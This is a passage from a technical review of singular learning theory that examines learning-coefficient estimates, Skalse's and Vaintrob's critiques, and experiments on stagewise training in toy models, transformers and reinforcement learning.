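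Part of the correlation follows from the method. The LLC estimator measures how much the loss rises when random noise moves the weights, and quantisation also moves the weights by small amounts, so a network sensitive to one is likely to be sensitive to the other. The estimates and the required number of levels also both rise during training, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. Still, although nobody knows the true coefficient for models of this size, a completely unreliable estimator would be unlikely to produce such a close correlation.

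The experiment does not test generalisation. If anything, the Pythia results show that a low estimate is not good in itself. Later checkpoints have higher estimates but are better language models because they have learned more. In the free energy formula, a low λ is an advantage only when comparing solutions with a similar loss.

### Skalse's polynomial example

Even if low estimates reliably went with good generalisation, the theory might not explain why. Joar Skalse (2023) argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* that it does not. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to prefer some functions over others that fit the training data equally well. For a Bayesian learner, this bias depends on the prior over parameters and the map from parameters to functions. The general theorems hold for a wide range of priors and any suitable analytic map, so Skalse concludes that they do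 not show whether the preferred functions are simple. He accepts that the theory guarantees good predictions on average over the model's own implicit prior, but this helps only if that prior suits the problems people want to solve.

His example is a model with 15 parameters that produces polynomials of degree four:

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃·x + θ₄θ₅θ₆·x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀·x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅·x⁴

The data consist of one point, (1, 1), which both the constant function 1 and x⁴ fit exactly. The constant is intuitively simpler. Skalse claims that x⁴ has the lower learning coefficient, because more directions in parameter space leave it unchanged, and that the learner is therefore biased towards the more complicated function.

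A calculation does not bear this out. Suppose first that x⁴ is the true function and the inputs vary enough to determine all five coefficients. The excess loss then lies between two positive multiples of the sum of squared errors in the coefficients:

θ₁² + (θ₂θ₃)² + (θ₄θ₅θ₆)² + (θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀)² + (θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅ − 1)²

No parameter appears in more than one term, so the terms' learning coefficients add up, and so do their values of m − 1. The square of a product of k parameters has λ = 1/2 and m = k. The last term is zero on a smooth surface, so it has λ = 1/2 and m = 1. If the true function is the constant 1 instead, the 1 moves from the last term to the first.

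| Coefficient of | Factors | λ in either case | m − 1 if x⁴ is true | m − 1 if the constant 1 is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| x | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| x² | 3 | 1/2 | 2 | 2 |
| x³ | 4 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |
| x⁴ | 5 | 1/2 | 0 | 4 |
| Total | 15 | 5/2 | 6 | 10 |

The function x⁴ and the constant function both have λ = 5/2, as does every other polynomial in the model. In both cases, the set of parameters that produce the function has ten dimensions. The multiplicity is 7 for x⁴ and 11 for the constant, so the low-loss volume around the constant is larger by a factor that grows like (−log ε)⁴ as ε goes to zero.

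The preference for the constant already appears at a moderate tolerance. If the prior spreads each parameter evenly between −2 and 2, all five coefficients are about 17 times as likely to lie within 0.1 of those of the constant 1 as within 0.1 of those of x⁴. A product of five random numbers is often close to zero, so the model is biased towards small coefficients for high powers.

With only the point (1, 1), the loss is proportional to (f(1) − 1)². The derivative of f(1) with respect to θ₁ is always 1, so the optimal set is a smooth surface and λ = 1/2 everywhere on it. The learning coefficient is the same for both functions, so the example does not show the bias towards complicated functions that Skalse describes. In a comment on the post, Daniel Murfet also doubted that the example worked, though he did not calculate the coefficients.

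### A model that favours any chosen function

The objection does not depend on that example. Another model with d parameters shows what Skalse wanted to show:

f(x) = g(x) + w₁³·h₁(x) + … + w_d³·h_d(x)

Here g is any fixed function, and h₁, …, h_d are linearly independent functions of the input. The model is analytic in its parameters. If g is the true function, the excess loss near w = 0 lies between two multiples of w₁⁶ + … + w_d⁶. Each parameter contributes 1/6, so λ = d/6. If every wⱼ is nonzero at the true function, the loss is quadratic nearby and λ = d/2.

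The function g has the lowest learning coefficient in the model, whether it is zero, a polynomial of degree 1,000 or a function that reproduces a set of random labels. With d = 30, its coefficient is 5, compared with 15 for a typical function. If the true function is a typical one with a loss 0.01 lower than g's, the difference of 10 in λ makes the comparison the same as the one between a simple and a complex region in the earlier table. Ignoring constants and noise, the posterior stays near g until there are about 9,100 examples.

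A change of variables explains the preference. With cⱼ = wⱼ³, the model becomes a linear regression with coefficients cⱼ. A flat prior on wⱼ becomes a prior density on cⱼ proportional to |cⱼ|^(−2/3), which is infinite at cⱼ = 0. Prior probability is therefore concentrated around g, and the low λ measures that concentration.

Watanabe's theorems still hold in this model. If g is the true function, the Bayes error is about d/(6n), a third of the error for a typical true function. The learner does well if the model's designer happened to choose the right g. For a neural network, the corresponding question is whether the functions with a low λ are the ones that occur in real data.

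### Murfet's reply and Kolmogorov complexity

Murfet accepted that a model can have a lower learning coefficient at a complicated function than at a simple one, but replied that the learning coefficient differs from Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that specifies a function from scratch on a universal computer. The learning coefficient measures how much more information is needed to make an almost correct parameter more accurate within a particular model.

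The learning coefficient and Kolmogorov complexity can differ even in regular models. In the linear regression f(x) = wx, the coefficient λ is 1/2 whether the true slope is 0 or a number with a billion random digits. The second function has a far higher Kolmogorov complexity, but each additional digit of accuracy requires the same number of extra bits in both cases. Conversely, replacing w by w³ lowers λ at slope 0 without changing the function. The codewords of Urdshals and colleagues also depend on the model. A distribution that occupies a large volume in one architecture has a short codeword there, but could have a long one in another architecture.

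Murfet also separates two questions that people often combine and call the generalisation puzzle. One is how a model with more parameters than data can generalise at all, when criteria such as BIC seem to imply that it can't. He thinks singular learning theory comes close to answering this, but lists three gaps: whether results for unlimited data apply in practice, how Bayesian error relates to the test error of a trained network, and whether conditions such as relatively finite variance hold.

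The other question is why neural networks in particular generalise well on natural data. Murfet agreed with Skalse that the theory does not answer it. An answer would need facts specific to neural networks, and he considered the known results for tanh, ReLU and linear networks far from sufficient. The theory does turn it into the more definite question of why the quantities that determine Bayesian error, λ and the singular fluctuation ν, are small for networks on such data. Skalse accepted this as a relevant step but expected to learn more by directly studying the map from parameters to functions.

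Skalse nevertheless expects low λ to go with simplicity in neural networks, and calls his own polynomial example pathological. Murfet said only that he believes the learning coefficient and Kolmogorov complexity are related. The exact results give Skalse's expectation some support, since λ is lower in linear networks when the true map has a lower rank, and the bound for deep ReLU networks is lower when a smaller network can produce the true function. In these cases, a function is simple if the architecture needs few units or directions to represent it. We don't know whether photographs and text are simple in this sense, and Murfet noted that researchers have no precise account of what makes a dataset natural.

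## Changes in the learning coefficient during training

As data accumulate, a Bayesian learner's posterior can shift in stages from simple regions with a high loss to more complex ones with a lower loss. Several researchers conjecture that ordinary training goes through similar stages, with the loss falling and the LLC rising at each change. They test this by estimating the LLC at training checkpoints and comparing the estimates with what the network has learned by each one.

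### More training steps are not more data

In the free energy formula, n is the number of examples, which stays the same however many steps a training run takes on them. Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023), in *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, trained small networks on 1,000 examples for 4,500 passes, or 225,000 steps. The loss stayed level for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The examples, and therefore the posterior, were the same at every step, so growth in the amount of data cannot explain these drops.

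The difference is smaller when every batch contains new examples. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) matches the two processes by setting n to the batch size times the number of steps. But the posterior still gives all n examples equal weight, while a gradient step uses only the current batch and scales with the learning rate. The posterior can also shift between distant regions because it covers the whole parameter space, whereas gradient descent has to pass through the points in between. Elliott and colleagues call the exact relationship an open problem and use the Bayesian theory only to generate predictions.

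A theory that doesn't involve a posterior makes a similar prediction. Gradient descent on a deep linear network tends to learn the true map one direction at a time, starting with the strongest. The loss stays almost constant near a saddle, then drops when the network learns the next direction. A saddle is a point where the gradient is zero but the loss still falls along some direction in parameter space. The rank of the map the network computes rises with each drop. Falling loss and rising complexity are therefore compatible with both theories.

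### A toy model with known solutions

The network that Chen and colleagues trained is small enough to compare the two processes directly. Nelson Elhage and colleagues introduced this toy model in 2022 to study superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions. It compresses six inputs into two numbers and tries to reconstruct them:

f(x) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The matrix W has two rows and six columns, so each input corresponds to a point in the plane. With six biases in b, the network has 18 parameters. Only one input at a time is nonzero, and its value is uniform between 0 and 1.

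Chen and colleagues proved that the columns of W form regular polygons at some critical points of the loss (points where the gradient is zero). In the 5-gon, five inputs lie at the corners of a pentagon and the network ignores the sixth. The 5⁺-gon is the same, except that the network always outputs 1/12 for the sixth input, that input's average value. The 6-gon represents all six inputs.

| Solution | Loss | λ | Free directions |
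|---|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 | 4 |
| 5⁺-gon | 0.06180 | 8.5 | 1 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 | 1 |

At these points λ is half the number of parameters that the data constrain. Rotating all the columns together never changes the output, so one direction is free. In the 5-gon, the bias of the ignored input can be any negative number and its column can be any sufficiently short vector, which adds three more free directions. That leaves 14 constrained parameters, so λ = 7.

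To observe the Bayesian transition, Chen and colleagues sampled the posterior for ten data sets at each of several sample sizes and classified the samples by their number of corners. The most common shape changed from the 5-gon to the 6-gon between n = 600 and n = 700. They had used the free energy formula to predict a transition at about n = 600. The classification became unreliable below n = 400.

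The agreement depends on more than the losses and coefficients in the table. If the losses enter the formula as printed, n times the loss difference equals 1.5 log n at about n = 445. The paper's likelihood contains half the squared error, which moves that point to about n = 1,010. Terms that do not grow with n must therefore also affect where the transition occurs.

Chen and colleagues then trained networks by stochastic gradient descent. One set of runs started near a 4-gon, and another set of 400 runs started from posterior samples for n = 100. The loss levelled off at the values of the known critical points, and solutions with a lower loss had higher LLC estimates. They call the loss and LLC curves "opposing staircases". The LLC estimates were negative at the most degenerate points, so only their order is informative there.

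None of the runs went from the 5-gon to the 6-gon, the clearest transition in the posterior. Some went from the 5-gon to the 5⁺-gon instead. By the leading terms of the formula, the 5⁺-gon never has more posterior probability than the 6-gon, because it has the same λ and a higher loss. The 5⁺-gon overtakes the 5-gon at about n = 1,600, or 3,500 with the factor of one half, and by then nearly all of the posterior is at the 6-gon.

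The researchers propose a weaker link, the Bayesian antecedent hypothesis, which holds that each transition in training has a corresponding Bayesian transition between the same two regions. The hypothesis concerns only those two regions, so a third region may hold nearly all of the posterior. By their analysis, every transition they saw has such a counterpart, except for two inconclusive cases. But six of the eight kinds of transition they list are between variants of the 4-gon, where the loss is not analytic and the free energy formula may not apply.

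### Stages in small transformers

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, process a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and use attention heads to move information between positions. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) tracked LLC estimates in two transformers. One was a language model with about three million parameters and two layers of attention heads, trained to predict the next token in ordinary text.

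The other network had about 50,000 parameters and learned linear regression from examples in its input. Each input sequence had its own hidden vector t, drawn from a Gaussian with mean zero. The network saw pairs of x and y, where y was t·x plus noise, and had to predict y for the next x. This is in-context learning, because the network has to infer t from the sequence without changing its weights.

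Hoogland and colleagues smoothed each LLC curve and placed a stage boundary wherever it levelled off. They then looked for changes in behaviour and internal structure during each stage.

| Model | Training steps | What the network learned or changed |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 0–900 | predicting from the current token alone |
| Language | 900–6,500 | common sequences of three or four tokens, use of position |
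| Language | 6,500–8,500 | heads that attend to the previous token |
| Language | 8,500–17,000 | induction heads |
| Language | 17,000–50,000 | no significant change found |
| Regression | 0–1,000 | predicting zero, the best guess without context |
| Regression | 1,000–40,000 | in-context learning |
| Regression | 40,000–126,000 | weaker on unusually large inputs, many weights fall to zero |
| Regression | 126,000–320,000 | the same, spreading to earlier layers |
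| Regression | after 320,000 | no significant change found |

Hoogland and colleagues checked the stages without using the LLC. For the first stage of the language model, they compared the model's predictions with the actual frequencies of token pairs. The match was closest near step 900, when the cross-entropy was only 0.3 nats above its minimum (a nat is the unit of information for natural logarithms). For the second stage, they set the part of the model that encodes position to zero. This hardly affected the test loss before step 900, but afterwards the losses with and without that part diverged.

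During the third and fourth stages, the model builds an induction circuit, which continues repeated text. If "the cat" appeared earlier and "the" appears again, the circuit predicts "cat". Heads in the first layer attend to the previous token, and induction heads in the second layer use this information to find what followed the earlier occurrence. Hoogland and colleagues measured both attention patterns directly. The induction heads formed during the fourth stage, when the model also became better at using its context.

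The match between stages and structures is imperfect. The score for previous-token heads kept rising through the fourth stage, and the heads that would later form the circuit began to work together during the second, before their attention patterns changed. Hoogland and colleagues also divided the run into stages before they searched for changes. With enough measures, such a search can find some change in almost any interval. A stricter test would fix the measures in advance and compare the LLC boundaries with randomly placed ones.

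Coincidence is less likely because training runs with other random seeds gave similar stages and because, in the regression model, Hessian statistics did not show the same clear boundaries. Hoogland and colleagues call their evidence preliminary and say that further work is needed to establish a causal connection.

Weight-refined LLCs, which are measured by varying only some of the network's weights, can link such curves to individual attention heads. George Wang, Jesse Hoogland and others estimated these LLCs for the heads of transformers and, according to Elliott and colleagues, could detect the heads taking on different roles during training.

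Later work on the same small language model used a related quantity called a susceptibility. It measures, up to a constant factor, how a head's weight-refined LLC would change if the training data contained slightly more of a particular token in a particular context. Each token in the text therefore has 16 susceptibilities, one per head. *Patterning* (Wang and Murfet, 2026) summarises a principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of heads whose susceptibilities vary most across tokens. The second component separated the induction heads and their first-layer partners from the other heads for several random seeds. This separation, which is derived from the shape of the loss, agrees with a classification based on attention patterns.

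### Stages in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a network learns from rewards rather than correct answers, and its own actions affect what data it sees. Elliott and colleagues extended Watanabe's theory to this setting. They replace the loss with the regret, which is the best achievable average return minus the current policy's average return, and assign each parameter a probability that falls exponentially with n times its regret. Under certain conditions, the free energy formula keeps its two leading terms, with the estimated regret in place of the training loss and λ as the learning coefficient of the regret. The proof for optimal policies assumes that no episode can have a higher return than the best average return from its starting position, which holds if the environment is deterministic and the model contains an optimal policy. For the suboptimal policies at which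 training pauses, the theorem needs a further condition that researchers must verify case by case.

Elliott and colleagues predicted that training would go from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret. They tested this with a simulated mouse that looks for cheese in an 11 × 11 grid. The network had 15 convolutional layers. In the main experiment, the cheese was in the top-left corner with probability 0.4 and otherwise in a random cell. The environment has only 14,520 states, so they could calculate the regret exactly.

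The mouse first moved up or left with equal probability, whatever it saw. Later it headed for the top-left corner and collected the cheese if it lay on the way. Finally it took a shortest path to the cheese. Across 25 runs, the estimates rose at each transition:

| Policy | Mean LLC estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Towards the corner, through the cheese if possible | 126 | 47 |
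| Directly to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

The order makes sense because a network that always gives the same two probabilities can ignore its input, so most of its weights have little effect on its behaviour. Researchers derived the direction from the theory beforehand, which makes the order stronger evidence than a pattern noticed afterwards.

However, these settings were chosen because they produced two transitions most often. When future rewards counted for more and the cheese was in a random cell in 60% or 70% of episodes, the runs skipped the middle policy. The saddle picture also predicts that a network will use more of its weights as it finds better policies, so the staircase again does not distinguish a Bayesian explanation from one based only on gradient descent.

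### Stages with a falling coefficient

The LLC estimate falls during some stages of training instead of rising. In the language model, it fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500, while the previous-token heads were forming. In the regression model, it fell from step 40,000 to step 320,000, while performance on typical inputs kept improving. In reinforcement learning, it fell slowly during the last phase of every run, although the policy hardly changed. It also fell during grokking.

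Transitions of this kind do not fit the usual Bayesian account. If a region has a lower λ and a loss that is no higher, the leading terms favour it at every n, so the posterior should never have been in the other region. The constant terms could reverse this in small samples. Suppose two regions have the same loss, but the one with the lower λ occupies so little of the prior that its constant term is 10 higher. If its λ is lower by 2, the posterior starts to favour it when 2 log n = 10, at about n = 148. Alternatively, gradient descent may reach a complex solution first and then drift to a simpler one at the same loss. Hoogland and colleagues note that this move would lower the free energy, but they regard a full explanation as an open problem.

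They propose a more specific explanation for the regression model. A transformer's final normalisation step multiplies each internal coordinate by a weight, and the output layer then computes the prediction from these coordinates. During the stages when the estimate fell, a large fraction of the normalisation weights and many of the output layer's weights went to zero. The prediction then depended on only a handful of coordinates, so many other parameters had little influence on the output.

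The two weights that multiply a coordinate cannot cause the fall by themselves, because λ is 1/2 whether their product must be zero or some other number. The LLC can fall only if some earlier weights affect the output through that coordinate alone, so that they stop mattering once the product is zero. The estimated LLC could fall even if the true LLC does not, because the estimator gives too low a value at a crossing.

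For the language model, Hoogland and colleagues suggest only that interactions between attention heads may be responsible. Elliott and colleagues think their networks converged to simpler representations of the same policy.

In reinforcement learning, the network's growing confidence could produce the same curve, as it can in image classifiers. Further training makes wrong moves less likely, which flattens the regret even if the way the network represents its policy doesn't change. The estimate could then fall without any change in the true coefficient.

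### Whether the estimate gives early warning

If the LLC changed before a network acquired a new ability, researchers could use it to anticipate the ability. *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers* (Billa, 2026) tested whether it does, using eight tasks that included copying, sorting, addition and multiplication. Billa trained transformers of six sizes on all the tasks at once and counted a task as learned when accuracy reached 50% and stayed there for three checkpoints. The LLC estimates cover only the smallest network, which has 405,000 parameters. They changed at the same time as behaviour, so they gave no early signal.

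This agrees with the work on grokking by Cullen and colleagues, in which the estimate followed the transition but did not predict it. However, Billa's sampler settings made an early signal hard to detect. The pull towards the trained weights had strength γ = 10,000, compared with 1 to 100 in the experiments of Lau and colleagues. A pull this strong keeps each weight within about 0.01 of its trained value. Unless nβ is very large, it also makes most directions contribute to the estimate roughly in proportion to their curvature, so the estimate behaves like a rescaled trace of the Hessian.

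The tasks also shared one network. The LLC estimate appears to describe the loss on all of them together, so changes connected with the other seven tasks could hide a change connected with one. Estimating a data-refined LLC for each task would be a fairer test.

Billa found that changes in another measure, RankMe, preceded learning on every hard task. RankMe estimates how many dimensions the network's internal representations occupy. It fell sharply within the first 1,000 steps and then recovered. This result is less impressive given that the hard tasks took thousands of steps to learn, so almost any change early in training would have come first. Billa concedes that RankMe does not indicate when one task will be learned relative to another.

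For monitoring, a delay matters less if the LLC can reveal changes that nobody knew to look for. Hoogland and colleagues argue that it can, because researchers can calculate it without first understanding how the network solves the task. They add that only large changes are likely to show up in the estimate for a whole network, and researchers still have to work out what each change means. The estimate can also change considerably while behaviour changes little, as it did during the slow decline in the last phase of reinforcement learning.

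### Changing the data to change the outcome

A change in the estimated learning coefficient as a network gains a new ability is weak evidence that the two are connected, because falling loss, growing weights and rising confidence during training can also affect the estimate. Researchers can avoid part of this problem with an intervention. They use the theory to calculate a change to the training data, predict the direction of its effect, and train new networks to test the prediction.

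Wang and Murfet call this approach patterning. They collect the susceptibilities in a matrix χ, with a row for each quantity they want to control and a column for each training example. If dh lists small changes in the weights of the examples, the predicted change in the quantities is

dμ = χ · dh

To produce a desired change, they solve this equation for dh using the pseudoinverse of χ, which gives the smallest dh that has the intended effect, if one exists.

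Wang and Murfet first applied this to the induction circuit. They used the second principal component to identify the tokens most closely connected with the circuit, mainly tokens in repeated text. They then multiplied the training loss on these tokens by 0, 1, 2 or 4 and trained four models with each factor. Almost no induction heads formed with a factor of 0, while with factors of 2 and 4 they formed earlier and more strongly. Unmodified models usually had one induction head and sometimes two, while models with a factor of 4 often had three.

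The susceptibilities identified the relevant tokens, but a researcher could have guessed the outcome, because a model that receives no training signal on repeated text is unlikely to learn to continue it. The experiment shows that susceptibilities can identify the training data responsible for a known circuit, but not that the LLC determines whether the circuit forms.

The same reservation applies to a study of physical data. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data*, trained a transformer to generate 16 × 16 grids in which occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top. They used susceptibilities at the cells required to complete such a path to predict that the network would learn the rule more easily from sparsely filled grids. Networks trained on data with more of these grids did learn it faster. This is to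 be expected, because a network that predicts cells from a grid's density alone has a loss of −log 0.35 ≈ 1.05 on a required cell at a density of 35%, but only 0.51 at 60%, so it gains more from learning the rule on sparse grids.

Wang and Murfet's second experiment is a more direct test because it targets the LLC of two solutions that fit the training data equally well. They trained transformers to decide whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested. The training data left out sequences such as "))((", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but in the wrong order. A network can therefore classify every training example correctly either by checking the nesting or by only counting the brackets. A network that checks nesting classifies almost all of the omitted sequences correctly, while one that only counts gets almost all of them wrong.

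If the two solutions have the same loss, the free energy formula favours the one with the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured how each training example affected the LLC of networks of each kind. Two types of sequence stood out:

- "Almost nested" sequences are correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. More of them should raise the LLC of the nesting solution and so favour counting.
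- "Almost equal" sequences have two brackets too many of one kind, and closing brackets are ahead for much of the sequence. More of them should raise the LLC of the counting solution and so favour nesting.

Both solutions classify all of these sequences correctly, so adding them does not directly train the network to use one rule over the other. Wang and Murfet trained 100 networks on each data set, using ten random seeds and ten orderings of the data. They also estimated the LLCs of 15 existing networks on the modified data.

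| Training data | Change in LLC estimates | Mean accuracy on the omitted sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 0.310 |
| More "almost nested" sequences | up for nesting, little change for counting | 0.004 |
| More "almost equal" sequences | down for both, most for nesting | 0.497 |

With more "almost nested" sequences, all 100 networks learned to count, and the estimates changed as predicted. With more "almost equal" sequences, a larger share learned nesting, but the estimate for counting fell instead of rising. The retraining result still fits the theory, because the estimate for nesting fell further, which shifted the difference between the two estimates in favour of nesting. However, this explanation relies on LLC estimates made after the data had changed, and the original calculation did not predict their direction correctly. Wang and Murfet suggest that the change in the data was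 too large for a method based on infinitesimal changes.

The bracket experiment is the best evidence so far that LLC estimates can help control what a network learns, but it does not show that the LLC caused the result. Changing the data also changes the gradients from the first step, so one rule may have become quicker to learn for reasons unrelated to its LLC. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to change the data in a way that alters the difference in LLC between the rules but not how quickly networks learn each one. Wang and Murfet also assume that stochastic gradient descent tends to find the solutions the posterior favours, which they describe as a hypothesis rather than a theorem.

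## Whether the infinite-data theory describes real networks

The theorems about λ hold for a fixed network as the number of examples grows without limit. Real data sets are finite and often contain fewer examples than the network has parameters. Critics doubt that the loss of a real network has many exact singularities, and that real data sets are large enough for the theorems to apply. They also point out that ReLU networks violate the assumption of an analytic loss.

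### Near-singular losses

Consider a loss with one parameter and a small constant δ:

K(w) = w⁴ + δw²

For the loss K(w) = δw² + w⁴, λ is 1/4 if δ is zero. If δ is positive, however small, λ is 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to w = 0. That term is larger than w⁴ only where w² is below δ, and K is below 2δ² there. For tolerances ε well above δ², the set where K is below ε has almost the same width as it would for w⁴ alone, so its volume scales with the exponent 1/4.

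A learner with n examples can hardly distinguish parameters whose losses differ by less than 1/n, so a tolerance of ε corresponds to about 1/ε examples. The table below shows the slope of log V(ε) against log ε for δ = 0.001.

| Tolerance ε | Corresponding number of examples | Exponent at this tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 100 | 0.251 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 | 0.262 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 0.362 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 100 million | 0.495 |

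The exponent changes at around a million examples. With 10,000 examples, the idealised loss w⁴ describes the learner much better than the exact learning coefficient does.

Other small changes remove the singularity too. Subtracting δw² from w⁴ produces two ordinary quadratic minima, and adding a small multiple of w moves the minimum to a point with positive curvature. Dmitry Vaintrob, who estimated learning coefficients for modular addition with Panickssery, raises this fragility as an objection in *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning*. He argues that a typical small error in an idealised model of the loss leaves no nontrivial singularity in the limit of infinite data. Even a very accurate idealised model therefore need not give the true λ.

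The network a·tanh(bx) shows the same effect. Its effective dimension is 1 if the true function is zero, but 2 if the true function is 0.01·tanh(x). With standard normal inputs, predicting zero in the second case lowers the average log-likelihood by only about 0.00002 per example. With fewer than about 50,000 examples, the total drop is less than one unit, so the data barely distinguish the two cases.

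Degeneracies that come from a symmetry of the architecture, such as the rescaling of ReLU units, survive such changes. In a linear network, multiplying one weight matrix by an invertible matrix and the next by its inverse doesn't change the function. Attention heads have a similar symmetry, because only the product of the query and key matrices determines where a head attends. In a standard transformer with a width of 768 and heads of dimension 64, this gives each head 4,096 free directions out of 98,304 query and key weights, or about 4%. Some degeneracies survive without a symmetry. If a ReLU unit is inactive on every input by a clear margin, small changes to its incoming weights have no effect, whatever the labels are.

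Vaintrob thinks symmetries account for only a small part of the degeneracy that researchers measure. If symmetries removed only a small fraction of the 1,649,402 parameters in the Inception network from the first section, λ would be about 825,000. With 50,000 images, λ/n would then be 16.5, but random guessing among ten classes gives a loss of only 2.3. Either the network has far more exact degeneracy than its symmetries provide, or 50,000 images are too few for the λ/n law to hold.

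### How much data the limit requires

Vaintrob's other main objection is that the number of examples needed to guarantee the theory's predictions may grow exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. The constant term in the free energy formula shows how this could happen. Suppose each of d parameters changes the low-loss volume by a fixed factor, so the constant is of order d. The term λ log n then dominates only when log n is well above d/λ. For a million parameters and λ = 10,000, n would have to be far larger than e¹⁰⁰.

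This is a worst case, and Vaintrob concedes that models often work long before their worst-case guarantees apply. He therefore gives two examples where he believes the theory fails.

One example is modular addition with a squared-error loss. Vaintrob cites an analysis based on mean-field theory, a method from physics that describes a wide network by the distribution of its units' weights instead of by each weight separately. In this analysis, a Bayesian learner draws each unit's weights almost independently from the same distribution, and the output is approximately correct because the units' random errors average out. The leading term of the free energy is then a fixed amount per unit, given by an integral over the distribution. Unlike a learning coefficient, this amount can be irrational. Vaintrob says that experiments confirm the analysis, and that it holds until the number of data points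 n is exponentially large in the number of units.

Cullen and colleagues' LLC estimates grew in proportion to the network's width, which fits this analysis and the formula from singular learning theory equally well. To distinguish between the two accounts, an experiment would have to measure the contribution per unit and how it changes with n.

Vaintrob's other example is a linear network with one hidden layer that has to reproduce a given matrix. If the matrix has low rank, some of its singular values are zero, and reduced-rank regression gives an exact λ. Trained weight matrices rarely have singular values that are exactly zero. Vaintrob says most of their singular values roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th is i^(−α) with α between about 0.3 and 0.5.

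With α = 0.5, the 100th singular value is 0.1 and the 101st is about 0.0995. For the matrix to behave as if it had rank 100, n must be much larger than 1/0.1² = 100, so that the 100th value is detectable, and much smaller than 1/0.0995² ≈ 101, so that the 101st is not. No sample size meets both conditions, and constant factors would shift both limits without creating a gap between them. By contrast, a matrix with singular values 1 and 0.001 behaves as if it had rank one over a wide range of sample sizes, up to about a million.

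Vaintrob concludes that the singular prediction is wrong even about how fast the free energy of power-law matrices grows. He omits the full calculation and acknowledges that treating one weight matrix in isolation is a rough model of a network.

### A calculation for the zero function

In *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it*, Vaintrob studies a network with an exact singularity. It has one input, 128 tanh units, one output and no biases, for 256 weights in total. The inputs are standard normal and the true function is zero.

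He expands the network's output in Hermite polynomials, which are orthonormal for normally distributed inputs. The loss is then proportional to the sum of the squared coefficients. For tanh, the squared coefficient of the polynomial of degree k shrinks roughly like e^(−π√k). With n examples, coefficients well below 1/n have no noticeable effect, so only polynomials up to a degree of about (log n/π)² matter. Half of these drop out because tanh is an odd function. Since the output is linear in the outgoing weights, each remaining polynomial adds at most about 1/2 to the LLC estimate, which gives the approximate bound

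λ̂ ≤ (log n)²/(4π²)

Vaintrob conjectures that the estimate grows like (log n)², and the free energy like (log n)³ instead of log n. His sampling experiment agreed with this, though he warns that sampling at low temperatures is unreliable. He took λ to be 64, and by the bound above, the estimate could not reach that value until n was about 7 × 10²¹.

But 64 is far too high, as Ben Gerraty, a doctoral student in singular learning theory at the University of Melbourne, pointed out in a comment. Vaintrob agreed and said Watanabe had sent him the same correction, but maintained that the argument still holds. Watanabe's exact formula for tanh networks gives λ = 260/46, or about 5.65. The bound reaches this value at about three million examples, which is a large data set for 256 weights but not an astronomical one.

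The objection applies again to wider networks. With 10,000 units, λ is 50, and the bound reaches it only when n is about 2 × 10¹⁹. These figures are approximate because they ignore constant factors in the coefficients. They are also lower limits, because the estimate may still be below λ when the bound reaches it. Gerraty also objected that in a linear network λ stops increasing with width, so a wider network need not require more data. Vaintrob accepted this for linear networks and for activation functions whose power series have few terms.

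The disagreement is partly about how much data is enough for the infinite-data theory to describe real networks. In a comment on Skalse's 2023 post, Vaintrob expected realistic sample sizes to be large enough for approximate singularities to show up in measurements.

### LLC estimates as thermodynamic measurements

Vaintrob still thinks LLC estimates measure something useful, even when there is no singularity. Panickssery and Vaintrob had already related the learning coefficient to statistical physics in *Investigating the learning coefficient of modular addition*. If the loss is treated as an energy and 1/(nβ) as a temperature, the estimate is the average energy above the minimum, divided by the temperature. It measures how quickly the volume of low-loss parameters shrinks as the loss tolerance is lowered near 1/(nβ), whatever the shape of the loss.

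If the volume is proportional to ε^λ, the mean and variance of nβK under the sampling distribution are both λ. The variance is a heat capacity, which is the name Vaintrob prefers for the estimate. If the volume does not follow a single power law, the mean and variance differ by the slope of the estimate against log(nβ).

A regular model can also produce a low estimate, so a low estimate is not evidence of a singularity. Suppose a regular model has 1,000 parameters whose curvatures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10⁻¹⁰. Its true λ is 500, and its loss has no singularities or flat directions. With a pull of γ = 1, even perfect sampling gives an estimate of only about 200 at nβ = 10,000 and about 300 at nβ = 1,000,000.

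Repeating the estimate at many temperatures tests for a single power law. If one singularity controls the volume over a wide range of temperatures, the estimate should stay almost constant across that range, though exact flat directions would also keep it constant. In *Memorization generalization in practice*, Vaintrob proposes such measurements and expects simple algorithms to give mostly flat curves, with jumps at temperatures where parts of the algorithm start or stop mattering. He argues elsewhere that, in the cases of interest, estimates do not level off, contrary to what singular learning theory predicts.

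On this reading, most of the experiments are still useful. The correlation between LLC estimates and compressibility in Pythia models is easier to understand, because Urdshals and colleagues allowed the loss to rise by 0.5, far from the limit of zero tolerance. They acknowledge that their LLC estimates probably differ from the true coefficients.

A finite-temperature value can also predict error better than the exact λ. For K = w⁴ + 0.001w² and n = 10,000, a calculation without noise gives an expected excess loss of about 0.27/n, while the exact λ of 0.5 gives a misleading limiting estimate of 0.5/n. The singular approximation is accurate at this sample size. For power-law matrices, both the approximation and the limiting estimate may be inaccurate.

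### ReLU networks and small data sets

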